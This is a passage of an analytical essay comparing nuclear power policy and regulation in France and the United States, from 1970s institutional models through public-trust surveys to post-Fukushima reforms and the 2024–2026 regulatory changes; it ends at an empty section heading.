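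The problem with the French game is that it treats the whole executive as a single player. Delmas and Heiman justify this by saying that the president and ministers are loyal to the same party and that senior officials share a background. Officials did close ranks in public, but they disagreed in private, as the CEA's military division and its head did after Three Mile Island. The president and the government also didn't always belong to the same party. When Lionel Jospin's left-wing government closed Superphénix, the president was the conservative Jacques Chirac. An election had brought a party that opposed the reactor into the executive, and the game leaves out this way for public opinion to change French policy.

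Both games are also weak because Delmas and Heiman built them to fit an outcome they already knew, without independently measuring anyone's preferred point or tolerable range. With enough freedom to place the points, they could have used a similar diagram to explain a French collapse and an American success. The model is useful because it states precisely how divided institutions could hurt an industry, but its match with the history of two countries is weak evidence that it is right.

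Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined a larger sample, antinuclear movements in 18 OECD countries before Chernobyl, and found a more modest role for institutions. Political institutions affected what happened to nuclear programmes, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which kinds of political opportunity mattered depended on those goals.

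Delmas and Heiman make one prediction that they could not have fitted to past events. They suggest that if an accident like Chernobyl happened in France, the press would end the government's advantage in information and the system would collapse completely and rapidly, whereas the American industry had declined gradually. This is plausible, since a government that has never let its critics win small victories may have no practice in making partial concessions. But the prediction does not follow from their game, in which the French public is not a player and so cannot make the system collapse, however much it knows. France has never had an accident on that scale, so the prediction is untested.

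## What surveys of the 1990s found about fear, trust and expert authority

Delmas and Heiman left the public out of their French game because they thought public opinion could not change nuclear policy. But if the French were less afraid of reactors than Americans, or had more confidence in the engineers who ran them, the state may have had little opposition to exclude. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1991 that the French generally accepted nuclear power. He attributed this to pride in a successful industry, a lack of other fuels, and an elite civil service that ordinary people trusted.

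Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet pointed out in *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* (1995) that Weinberg had no survey evidence for this. The French studies available to them contradicted it. Bastide and colleagues (1989) reported that 63% of a representative sample considered nuclear plants dangerous.

### French and American fears

*Nuclear power and the public* (Slovic, Flynn and colleagues, 2000) compares surveys of national samples in France and the United States, taken at the same time in the early 1990s. Poumadère and Mays, who worked on the comparison, report in *Energy Risk Regulation in France* (1997) that 1,500 French residents ranked 25 hazards by the risk to public health. Radioactive waste was among the top five, along with chemical pollution, AIDS, street drugs and tobacco.

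Many French people had much the same frightening images of radiation and disaster as Americans, according to Palfreman in *Why the French Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for the American television series Frontline. Palfreman attributes the greater French acceptance of reactors to trust in the officials and engineers in charge and a feeling that the country needed nuclear power. Viklund (2003), in *Risk Policy*, cites a 1995 analysis by Poumadère that similarly found the French more trusting than the Americans, although they perceived larger risks.

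This result is odd because, within each country, people with more trust perceived less risk. Something other than trust might raise the French ratings. Suppose a trusting person rates each hazard one point lower than a distrustful person in the same country, but French people of both kinds rate every hazard two points higher than their American counterparts. France would then have a higher average for perceived risk even if more of its people were trusting. The extra two points could come from real worry or from a different way of using the scale.

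The French and American publics also differed in how much benefit they saw in nuclear power. *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* (Slovic, 1994) reports that American studies since the 1970s had found that people saw very little. In an early study, two of three groups of laypeople ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The same laypeople ranked medical X-rays, which also involve radiation, fairly low in risk.

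The French felt they needed nuclear power partly because of the nuclear programme itself. Poumadère and Mays note that French households used electric heating more than households anywhere else. By the 1990s people could reasonably say that they needed the reactors, whether or not they had thought so in 1974.

### How trusting the French were by European standards

The French look less trusting when compared with other Europeans. Viklund used surveys from four countries in 1996, around the tenth anniversary of Chernobyl, with about 1,350 respondents in France. Respondents used eight-point scales to rate risks and their trust in the authorities to protect people from them. The last column shows the correlation between trust in the national government's competence in a nuclear accident and the belief that nuclear power in one's own country was safe, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect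 one.

| Country | Average perceived risk, all hazards | Trust in authorities on nuclear risks | Correlation of trust in government competence with perceived nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.49 | 2.45 | 0.11 |
| Spain | 4.12 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| United Kingdom | 3.22 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| Sweden | 3.01 | 2.94 | 0.39 |

French respondents perceived the largest risks and trusted the authorities about as much as British and Spanish respondents did. Sweden had the most trusting public, although its official policy was to give up nuclear power by 2010. This contrast between France and Sweden is the opposite of what one would expect if public trust were what allowed a country to build reactors.

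Trust in the government's competence was also almost unrelated to whether French people thought their reactors were safe. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in their answers, compared with 42% in Britain (these shares are squared correlations). Viklund found a stronger relationship in France with trust in the information that authorities would give in an accident, which accounted for 13% of the variation there and none in Sweden or Spain. Perhaps after the dispute over Chernobyl's fallout, the French doubted their officials' honesty more than their skill, though 13% is still a small share. Only 45% of those approached in France replied, so small differences between the countries mean little.

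Wiegman and colleagues compared France with the Netherlands, which had two working reactors. They mailed questionnaires to scientists and social scientists at universities and got back 101 from the Netherlands and 86 from France. They did not survey the general public because they expected to find too few Dutch supporters of nuclear power. The results therefore describe academics, who may know more than other people about reactors and feel freer to criticise the state.

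The French academics rated the probability of harm from nuclear power at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the Dutch, but they also expected more benefits. Their general attitude was more negative, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. France had the larger nuclear programme, but its respondents were no more trusting than the Dutch. Both groups rated their government's expertise at 3.0, and the French rated the credibility of official information at 3.2, against 3.1 for the Dutch.

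Wiegman and colleagues also asked what people would do if their government planned more nuclear plants, such as protesting to the local council or taking legal action. The French were more inclined to act (3.2 on a five-point scale, against 2.5) but felt less able to (2.1 against 2.8). Wiegman and colleagues blame a "repressive bureaucratic central government" for making people feel powerless. This is a strong conclusion from 86 questionnaires that did not ask why people felt unable to act. But the French also felt less able to act against coal plants, which suggests they felt powerless in politics generally, not only over reactors.

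### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who led the comparison of France and the United States, thought that distrust was the central problem of American nuclear power. He argued that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. One theft is enough to show that an accountant is dishonest, but a single day without a theft doesn't show that the accountant is honest. Similarly, it takes many years without an accident to show that reactors are safe, and one accident anywhere in the world can seem to prove that they are not.

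In April 1992, Slovic tested how good and bad news affect trust. Participants read 45 invented news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant, according to the data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). They judged each event on its own and said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much. Bad news generally lowered trust more than good news raised it.

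The experiment measured how people expected to react, which may differ from how they do react. It also could not ensure that the good and bad events were equally important. A serious accident is bigger news than a good inspection report, so it should change opinions more even if people weigh good and bad evidence equally. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later ran a similar test in Britain with genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with firm views tended to interpret events in line with their existing beliefs. Trust may therefore be fragile mainly among people who have not made up their minds.

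Viklund's results also cast doubt on how much trust matters. Trust in the authorities accounted for only 9% of the variation in perceived nuclear risk in France and 12% in Sweden. Viklund cites the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's suggestion that people may consider experts honest and competent but still believe that scientific knowledge of a hazard is too limited. A more trustworthy regulator would not reassure someone who thinks this way.

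The asymmetry fits France less well than Three Mile Island, where local confidence in the government kept falling for a year. If French support for reactors depended on trust, the authorities' statements about Chernobyl should have done it lasting damage. But Palfreman reports that most polls in the 1990s still found about two-thirds of French people strongly in favour of nuclear power. Either the French had forgiven their officials, or they supported reactors for other reasons.

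### How each country tests what experts claim

Surveys measure trust as a feeling that individuals have about officials. Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and politics, starts instead from a country's habits. She uses the term *civic epistemology* for the ways a society expects people to produce, test and challenge claims to knowledge before it bases public decisions on them. In the United States, rival experts contest claims in public, as they did in the reactor hearings and the public inquiries after Three Mile Island, and a claim gains authority by surviving attack. An agency that hides unwelcome evidence, as the AEC did with its cooling tests, therefore loses much of its standing.

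Jasanoff developed the idea mainly by comparing the United States with Britain and Germany, so applying it to France is an extrapolation. In the French version, a claim would gain authority from the standing of the state body that makes it. Claude Mandil, a senior official at the Ministry of Industry, described something like this to Palfreman: "We like our engineers and our scientists and we are confident in them."

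Poumadère and Mays's 1995 interviews with French regulators and oil companies provide some support for this. They note that France's administrative model is still largely Napoleonic and older than its democratic institutions. They also examined the report of a national debate on energy and the environment, which two ministries sponsored in 1994. Citizens' groups took part and discussed costs and pollution critically, but the report hardly mentioned risk. In parts of the energy sector, officials deliberately avoided stating a numerical limit for tolerable risk. Poumadère and Mays suspect they did so partly because the public was not ready to discuss such numbers, and that this avoidance kept the public unready.

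However, the same interviews suggest that people in France did not simply defer to experts. Insiders described nuclear power as a special case, in which public fears and demands for visible control had shaped regulation more than in other industries. France also had its own critical experts, such as those at CRIIRAD. The CFDT union raised technical problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Resources, and the nuclear establishment often took its complaints seriously. American whistle-blowers had no similar organisation to support them.

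The French version of the idea probably describes how officials settled technical questions among themselves better than it describes what the public believed. Ministers may accept an official body's word as final while many citizens doubt it. Polls taken just after Three Mile Island had already found that most French people expected not to be told the truth about an accident.

### Trust or resignation

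Some French people said they trusted the managers of their reactors, and that trust may have led them to let the programme go ahead. But the programme may also have produced the trust. If people were resigned to it, as Nelkin thought, they may have told interviewers they trusted the engineers because it is uncomfortable to depend on people one distrusts. Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, blames a closed technocratic elite for the gap it sees between what the public wanted and what the state built.

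The feeling of powerlessness among the French academics fits this second explanation, but one study that Wiegman and colleagues cite counts against it. People who live near a nuclear plant tend to accept nuclear power more than others. In 1984, George Rogers tested whether they were playing down the risk to reconcile themselves to a situation they had not chosen. He found no support for that, and only weak evidence that they had grown used to the plant or benefited from it economically.

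Surveys taken at a single time cannot distinguish trust from resignation. France committed itself to reactors in 1974, and these surveys date from about twenty years later, so they cannot show how much people trusted the engineers when the decision was made. Researchers would have needed to question the same people before and after the decision, and to ask whether they would stop the programme if they could. The word "trust" is also ambiguous. SciPod (2023), summarising later research on the nuclear sector, distinguishes constructive mistrust from dysfunctional distrust, and necessary trust from dangerous overtrust. A low score on a trust scale could therefore reflect either healthy scepticism or complete alienation.

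People's reactions to nuclear waste are more informative. In the 1980s French engineers began drilling in rural areas to find a burial site for the most radioactive waste, and were astonished when people rioted. Palfreman reports that some of these areas had earlier lobbied for a nuclear power station. In Civaux, a village with a plant under construction, nobody he spoke to expressed any fear, and people welcomed the jobs. A burial site offered no comparable benefit. In 1990 the government halted the work and passed the problem to parliament.

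The rioters did not trust the state's engineers completely, but they had not given up all hope of influencing them either. The riots suggest that acceptance of reactors depended heavily on what local people got in return. People may still have been resigned to the reactors themselves, since dozens were already running, while an unbuilt waste site could still be stopped.

Christian Bataille, the member of parliament who took over the problem, talked to the protesters and found that they objected above all to *permanent* burial, which sounded to them like abandoning the waste. He proposed storing it so that later generations could retrieve it, against the advice of technical experts, who warned of higher costs. His 1991 law provided for research laboratories and left the final choice to parliament in 2006. Several regions then applied to host a laboratory, hoping for money and scientific jobs.

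## Fukushima and the nuclear reforms since, 2011 to 2026

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Honshu shut down eleven Japanese reactors. Three were at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami arrived within an hour and knocked out most of the plant's electrical power. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the American rule that followed, estimates that the wave was more than 14 metres high. Without that power the operators could not keep water flowing over the fuel, and three cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

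Blandford and May consider it misleading to call the tsunami a once-in-a-thousand-years event, as some people did. People had foreseen the risk of such a wave and disregarded it, and mistakes in siting, design and response made the accident much worse. Some had used the same label for an earlier flood in France, at the Blayais plant near Bordeaux in 1999, which released no radioactivity. With so many reactors running for decades, rare events are bound to happen somewhere. If 200 sites each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of such a flood every year, one of them would flood about every five years.

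Fukushima is the best of the three accidents for comparing France and the United States because it happened far from both, did neither any significant harm, and involved American-designed reactors in a rich democracy. Some French officials and industry figures still presented it as peculiar to Japan. According to Tillement and Borraz, these figures stressed the size of the tsunami, Japan's lack of an independent regulator and an excessive Japanese respect for hierarchy.

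### The American response

The NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, much further than the Japanese government's evacuation zone, based on its own assessment of a spent fuel pool there. *“Worst Cases” Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context* (Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid, 2021) compares the responses of the United States, France and the European Union, and argues that this advice turned a Japanese nuclear crisis into an institutional crisis for the American regulator.

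The NRC also set up a task force of senior staff, which reported in July 2011. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that reactors there could keep running. But they described the NRC's rules as a patchwork. Some defences against the worst accidents existed only as voluntary industry programmes, and they thought these should not substitute for requirements.

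The task force made twelve recommendations. The most legally important was the first, to redefine "adequate protection" of the public to cover some accidents worse than those a plant was designed for, as the NRC had done for security threats after the attacks of September 2001. The definition matters because of the NRC's backfit rule, which limits new requirements for existing plants. The NRC tightened this rule in the 1980s, after ordering many changes because of Three Mile Island. A change must normally improve safety substantially and be worth its cost, unless it is needed for adequate protection. The commissioners used the task force's reasoning for one major order but never adopted it as a general policy.

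The industry acted before the NRC had decided what to require. Under a programme called FLEX, companies put portable pumps, generators and batteries in several places at each plant, and more in two regional depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012) complained that companies were moving too hastily, before the NRC could specify what the public needed.

On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to be able to cool its fuel indefinitely without its installed alternating-current power supply, and to fit reliable water-level gauges to its spent-fuel pools. It later accepted the industry's FLEX guide as a way to meet the cooling requirement. Because the order made this capability compulsory, Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid overstate the case when they write that the NRC has little authority over the design of such voluntary plans. But the industry had already decided what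 form its solution would take by the time the NRC judged it.

The commissioners dropped several of their staff's other proposals:

- **Filtered vents.** Staff wanted to order filters for the vents of reactors with containments like Fukushima's. In March 2013 a majority ordered stronger vents but no filters. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) called this "a Fukushima lesson unlearned". EDF had fitted sand filters after Three Mile Island.
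- **Guidelines for managing a core melt.** In August 2015 the commissioners told staff to leave these voluntary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* objected that the NRC was letting the industry regulate itself.
- **New estimates of floods and earthquakes.** The NRC had asked utilities to recalculate these hazards with modern methods, and staff wanted emergency strategies to take account of the results. In January 2019 the commissioners removed this from the final rule, along with specific requirements for drills and training.

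The 2019 vote was three to two. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the majority found no evidence that the deleted items would increase safety substantially, the standard set by the backfit rule. Emergency equipment now had to withstand only hazards as large as those assumed in the plant's original design. The remaining requirements cost only about $110,000 per site, because utilities had already carried out most of them under the 2012 orders.

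Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenting commissioners, called the outcome "a complete U-turn", as quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners in partisan vote slash agency rulemaking*. Exchange Monitor reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked the commissioners whether the industry had used a "back door" to reach them after public comments closed. Whitehouse and another senator conceded that most of the industry had already dealt with the flood and earthquake risks. The NRC could also still order changes at individual plants. The practical loss was therefore probably smaller than Baran's phrase suggests, though a company can quietly let a voluntary measure lapse.

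Opponents used the access points they had, with modest results. In July 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council filed five petitions for new rules, based solely on the task force's report. The NRC finally closed them with the weakened rule of 2019. The accident did not stop new construction either. In February 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence did not require the company to make the Fukushima changes.

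Vogtle's combined licence authorised both construction and operation, which removed most of the second licensing decision that had been costly for earlier utilities. A legal challenge failed. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at a cost of more than $30 billion. Poor construction management and the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, harmed the project far more than its opponents did, which supports Jasper's view of the earlier American delays.

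### The French response

In 2011, EDF created a Nuclear Rapid Response Force, known by its French initials FARN. It can bring people and equipment to a damaged plant in less than 24 hours. The force could intervene from 2012 and became fully operational in 2016. Like FLEX, FARN uses mobile equipment, but France had a single operator and so could create one national force for all its plants.

The regulator, ASN, also demanded permanent changes. In January 2014 it set detailed requirements for a *hardened safety core*, a limited set of equipment at each plant that has to survive earthquakes, floods and other events worse than the plant was designed for. Even if everything else fails, this equipment should keep the fuel cool and limit any radioactive release.

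The requirements were ambitious, but EDF has been slow to meet them. Institut négaWatt's *Les mesures de renforcement du parc nucléaire français 10 ans après Fukushima* (2021) found that FARN was essentially in place after ten years. EDF finished installing the emergency diesel generators in February 2021, more than two years late, but had not yet installed other parts of the hardened core. According to ASNR, the last reactors will get these parts by 2040, 29 years after the accident. The work includes a new system to remove heat from the reactor building after a core melt and one to supply water from a protected source.

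The two countries' licences partly explain why France required more. A French reactor's authorisation has no end date, but the regulator reviews the reactor's safety every ten years, and EDF has to bring it closer to the standard of the newest plants. An American licence runs for a fixed term, during which the backfit rule limits new requirements. On paper, an investor in an existing plant is therefore now better protected from new requirements in the United States than in France, the reverse of what Delmas and Heiman found for the 1970s. But ASN accepted a very long timetable, so the French requirements were less severe than they looked.

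In 2014 the French government published its first national plan for a major nuclear accident. Defence officials, ASN, IRSN and the three nuclear operators helped write it. Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid think the plan's language of wartime mobilisation shifted the government's focus from radiation protection to control over territory and people.

Accounts differ on how much all this changed French nuclear safety. IRSN's *Anticipation and Resilience* (2021) ranks Fukushima with the two earlier accidents for its effect on safety. Tillement and Borraz, who observed France's national emergency exercises for a research project, saw few significant changes apart from FARN. They suggest that the institutions created after Chernobyl absorbed the shock, and that close relations between EDF, ASN and IRSN soon returned to normal. Both judgements can be right, because France bought a lot of new equipment but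 left the same organisations to decide what was safe enough.

### Stress tests and the German exit

Within days of the accident, some Europeans were calling for a "stress test" of every reactor in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to carry out the tests as inspections in which it would see the original data, rank the reactors and publicly name those that failed. Member states refused to give an EU institution that much authority over their plants.

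They agreed instead on a three-stage review. Each operator assessed its own plants, the national regulator checked the results, and experts from other countries then examined the regulator's report. Unlike ordinary safety studies, which usually estimate how likely an accident is, the stress tests assumed that an extreme event had happened, however improbable, and examined how the plant would cope. A separate group handled terrorism, so the tests left out some of the ways a plant might lose power and cooling.

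The reviews did not force any country to close a reactor. In October 2012 the Commission estimated that the improvements they identified would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion. A 2014 directive made peer reviews regular and set a safety objective for the whole EU. National regulators still made the final decisions, but they now had to justify them to foreign colleagues, including some from countries without reactors.

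Germany took part in the same tests but decided to close its reactors before the tests were complete. An earlier coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. A few days after the accident, her government ordered the oldest plants to shut down for three months. Less than two weeks later, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time.

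At the end of June 2011, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by 2022. It did so even though an official panel of reactor experts had found German plants fairly robust. Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission, which thought the country could give up nuclear power within a decade. The utilities sued, and in 2016 the constitutional court upheld the phase-out but required some compensation. The government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion. The last three reactors shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

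The German case fits Koopmans and Duyvendak's argument that an accident matters most where politics is already moving against nuclear power. However, reactors produced less than a quarter of Germany's electricity in 2010 and about three-quarters of France's. Even with Germany's institutions and parties, a French government would have found it much harder to abandon nuclear power.

### How French elections changed the policy and changed it back

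In November 2011, with a presidential election approaching, the Socialists and the Greens agreed to close 24 of France's 58 reactors by 2025. The Socialist candidate, François Hollande, adopted a weaker version, promising to close the Fessenheim plant and cut the nuclear share of electricity to 50%. He won in May 2012. A law of August 2015 set 2025 as the deadline for the 50% target.

No government came close to meeting the 50% target. In 2019, under President Emmanuel Macron, parliament postponed the deadline to 2035. Fessenheim, France's oldest working plant, on the German border, closed in 2020, and EDF received compensation. Macron changed course in February 2022, announcing six new large reactors and studies for eight more. A law of June 2023 abolished the target.

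Elections had therefore moved official policy in both directions within twelve years, which Delmas and Heiman's French game cannot explain. Elections had much less effect on the reactors themselves. The left dropped the Plogoff project after 1981, closed Superphénix after 1997 and, in 2012, promised to close Fessenheim. Each time it gave opponents of nuclear power one prominent victory and kept most of the fleet. The closure of Fessenheim is the one part of the 2011 pact that nobody can easily reverse. According to *Fessenheim 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026), the government signed the decree for dismantling the plant on 1 May 2026, and the work will take about twenty years.

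### The merger of ASN and IRSN

In early 2023, the French government unexpectedly proposed merging ASN, which made safety decisions, with most of IRSN, which supplied the technical advice. It added the plan to a bill meant to speed up nuclear construction. IRSN's employees went on strike, and in March the National Assembly voted to keep the two bodies separate. The next day, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the energy minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, promised to try again. The Intersyndicale IRSN (2023), an alliance of the institute's unions, thanked the deputies for writing the two-body system into law.

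That victory lasted about a year. The government introduced a separate bill in December 2023. An Assemblée nationale committee deleted the article creating the new authority, but the full house restored it, and parliament gave final approval on 9 April 2024. The Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority, ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025.

The government's case for a single authority was mainly about workload. *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024), a summary by the Sénat, the upper house, lists the coming tasks, including new reactors, small reactors from start-ups, a deep waste repository and decisions on running old plants beyond 50 or 60 years. It says that friction between the two existing bodies slowed decisions and that neither could easily find enough specialists. In an emergency, a single authority could also give the public one clear message.

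Critics thought the separation between IRSN and ASN was a safeguard. *Pour une sûreté nucléaire robuste, fiable et transparente* (Guimbretiere, 2024), a statement for the CFDT union, compared IRSN to the forensic police and ASN to the judge. It also pointed out that debate on the bill began on the anniversary of the Fukushima accident, which was as severe as it was partly because of regulatory failures. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 11 mars 2024* (2024), one speaker warned that abolishing a body people had come to trust would revive their fears and endanger the investment the government wanted. Lorino, an academic, saw a risk of a significant step backwards after decades of growing public participation.

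The Senate acted on part of this criticism. IRSN advised on about 300 cases a year, but the government's bill would have kept expertise separate from decisions in only about 30 of them, those that went to the authority's commissioners. Senators extended the separation to every case that needed expert assessment, so the person responsible for the assessment cannot also prepare or make the decision. They also required expert findings to be published and created an ethics commission to prevent conflicts of interest. Most of these changes survived in the final law.

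The merger placed the safety experts in ASNR, which is independent of EDF and of ministers, so they have not returned to a body that promotes nuclear power. ASNR looks more like the NRC, which has always employed both its experts and the people who decide. The remaining danger is that experts may soften an inconvenient opinion if they know what the decision-makers in their own organisation want. Publishing the experts' opinions would help to expose this only if they write down their disagreement.

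ASNR's first two years offer little evidence either way. ASNR (2026) reports that the ethics commission began work only in December 2025 and that the authority was still reorganising its main technical departments. It had found no obstacle in its technical review of the first two new reactors, at Penly in Normandy. It also planned to focus on the most important risks and limit how long its reviews take, which could reflect better priorities or government pressure. In November 2026 it opened a facility at Cadarache to test passive safety systems, which World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) says will support independent assessments of new designs. ASNR can still do its own research, an ability some critics had feared it would lose in the merger.

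### American reform and the return of Three Mile Island

The American changes were more abrupt. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders meant to raise the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also required the agency to reorganise, cut staff and reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The NRC had nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and until November 2026 to finish it, with the White House reviewing the drafts.

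The same order reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows. Congress had strengthened the committee after the Detroit affair. Another order let the Department of Energy approve test reactors without an NRC licence. The department succeeded the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear power, so this partly undid the 1974 separation of promotion from regulation. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said he was removed without cause and contrary to law.

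Some of the rule changes had broader support. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a separate set of licensing rules for new reactor designs, known as Part 53. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and directed the agency to pay more attention to the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC's reviews were also getting faster. In December 2025 it completed the safety review of a reactor planned by the company TerraPower in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application.

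The Supreme Court also narrowed opponents' options. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided six days after Trump signed the orders, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental reviews, which weakens the kind of challenge that succeeded in *Calvert Cliffs*. In June 2025, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Court held that Texas could not challenge a licence for storing nuclear waste because it had not been a party to the NRC's proceeding. The ruling makes the NRC's decisions about whom to admit to a hearing much more important.

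The plan to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island shows how much American attitudes have changed. The 1979 accident did not damage this reactor, which closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced that it would reopen the plant and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years, to match the power used by Microsoft's data centres. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, supported the project. In 2025 the federal government lent Constellation $1 billion, and the company was aiming to restart the reactor in 2027.

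### Whether the old contrast still holds

The old description of a contested American regulator and an insulated French one is now only partly right. American outsiders can still request hearings and sue, but they have fewer chances to stop a plant late in construction and less reason to expect help from the courts. Much of the pressure on the NRC now comes from a president and an industry that think it too cautious. France has become more open. Expert advice is public by law, and strikes and a parliamentary vote held up the government's merger for a year. In June 2026, ASNR, the national transparency committee and ANCCLI, the federation of local information committees, described debate and local vigilance as essential to the French model (ANCCLI, 2026).

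France and the United States still differ in how they impose technical requirements on existing plants. American commissioners argued in public over a rule, and utilities could use the backfit test to resist it. The French regulator could demand more, but it worked out the details over many years with EDF and a small group of experts. French citizens still have no hearing in which to challenge the result.

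Both governments want more reactors and faster reviews. France passed a law after two parliamentary battles, and the law includes some of its critics' demands. Trump relied largely on executive orders, which a later president can revoke. A company planning a reactor in the United States that will take ten years to build therefore cannot be sure which rules will apply when it opens. American utilities faced similar uncertainty in the 1970s.

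## Rival explanations and statistical tests

When oil prices rose sharply in 1973, France ordered more reactors, and American utilities soon began to cancel theirs. Courts and hearings are one possible reason the two countries diverged, but they also differed in how much fuel they had, who owned their utilities and how they bought reactors. If those differences were enough to produce this divergence, political institutions mattered much less than Delmas and Heiman thought.

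### The economic case

Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Koomey and Hultman's earlier, longer analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), found that utilities cancelled more than half of all the reactors they ever ordered, including every one ordered after 1973.

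Utilities had overestimated how much electricity people would want. American consumption grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 to the early 1970s, then by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Demand almost doubles in ten years at 7% growth but rises by only about a third at 3%, so many plants begun in the early 1970s would not be needed. Utilities usually aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. Their actual margin was 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

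Borrowing also became extremely expensive, with interest rates peaking at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Some utilities had started building with as little as 10% of the design complete, which exposed them to costly changes later. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to bear cost overruns instead of passing them on to customers. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these problems, together with the industry's loss of credibility, did more than the accident to prevent new orders. They say that nobody will probably ever know exactly how much each factor contributed.

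The 40% figure is a good argument against blaming Three Mile Island, but it is weak evidence about the role of institutions. The hearings, the courts and the state utility commissions were all in place before 1979, so they could have contributed to the early cancellations too. The accident also did not necessarily cause the other 60%, since spare capacity and high interest rates lasted well into the 1980s.

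Some researchers still see the accident as the main cause. A paper subtitled *how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues that it turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then. The accident probably did hurt plants that were partly built. In Koomey and Hultman's data, construction times rose most for plants begun in 1973 and 1974. Those plants may have been far enough along by 1979 for new safety rules to force expensive rework.

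Costs also varied with politics. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more favourable to environmental protection. Coal plants showed no such pattern, although they faced the same interest rates and much the same builders. The paper treats this as only suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs, but the contrast with coal makes a purely economic explanation less likely. High interest rates also add more to the cost of a plant that takes longer to build, so the economic and institutional explanations partly depend on each other.

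### Fuel and ownership in France

France had little cheap coal and imported most of its energy. An American utility could burn domestic coal if a nuclear project went badly, but the French government had no comparable alternative. The oil shocks therefore made reactors look more necessary in France but unneeded in the United States.

Yet France also ended up with too many reactors. By the mid-1980s, they supplied 65% to 70% of its electricity, and EDF sometimes had to run them below capacity. Slow demand therefore can't be the whole reason for the American cancellations. It mattered more in the United States partly because most utilities there were private companies, which could lose their shareholders' money on an unneeded plant. EDF belonged to the state, which wanted the reactors built. It had no shareholders to answer to, and no independent commission could refuse to let it charge customers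 for the reactors.

State ownership is also an institution, but a different one from the courts and hearings in Delmas and Heiman's account. If ownership was decisive, a private French utility might have cancelled its plants even without opposition. France had no such utility for comparison, but the United States had a large federally owned utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also cancelled several reactors in the 1980s. This suggests that public ownership alone was not enough to keep a programme going.

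Ifri's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* challenges the common assumption that other governments did far more for their nuclear industries than the US government did. France's advantage may have come less from generous support than from having one publicly owned buyer that could order the same design many times. That advantage had limits. Koomey and Hultman point out that French reactor costs also rose, even though France had no accident like Three Mile Island.

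A shortage of fuel can outweigh even a very bad accident. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes huge Ukrainian protests against nuclear power in 1989, driven partly by its association with Soviet rule. After independence, the country badly needed electricity and came to depend on its reactors. But Italy was about as short of fuel as France and gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, so energy dependence does not fully explain countries' nuclear policies either.

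### Accidents in the construction record

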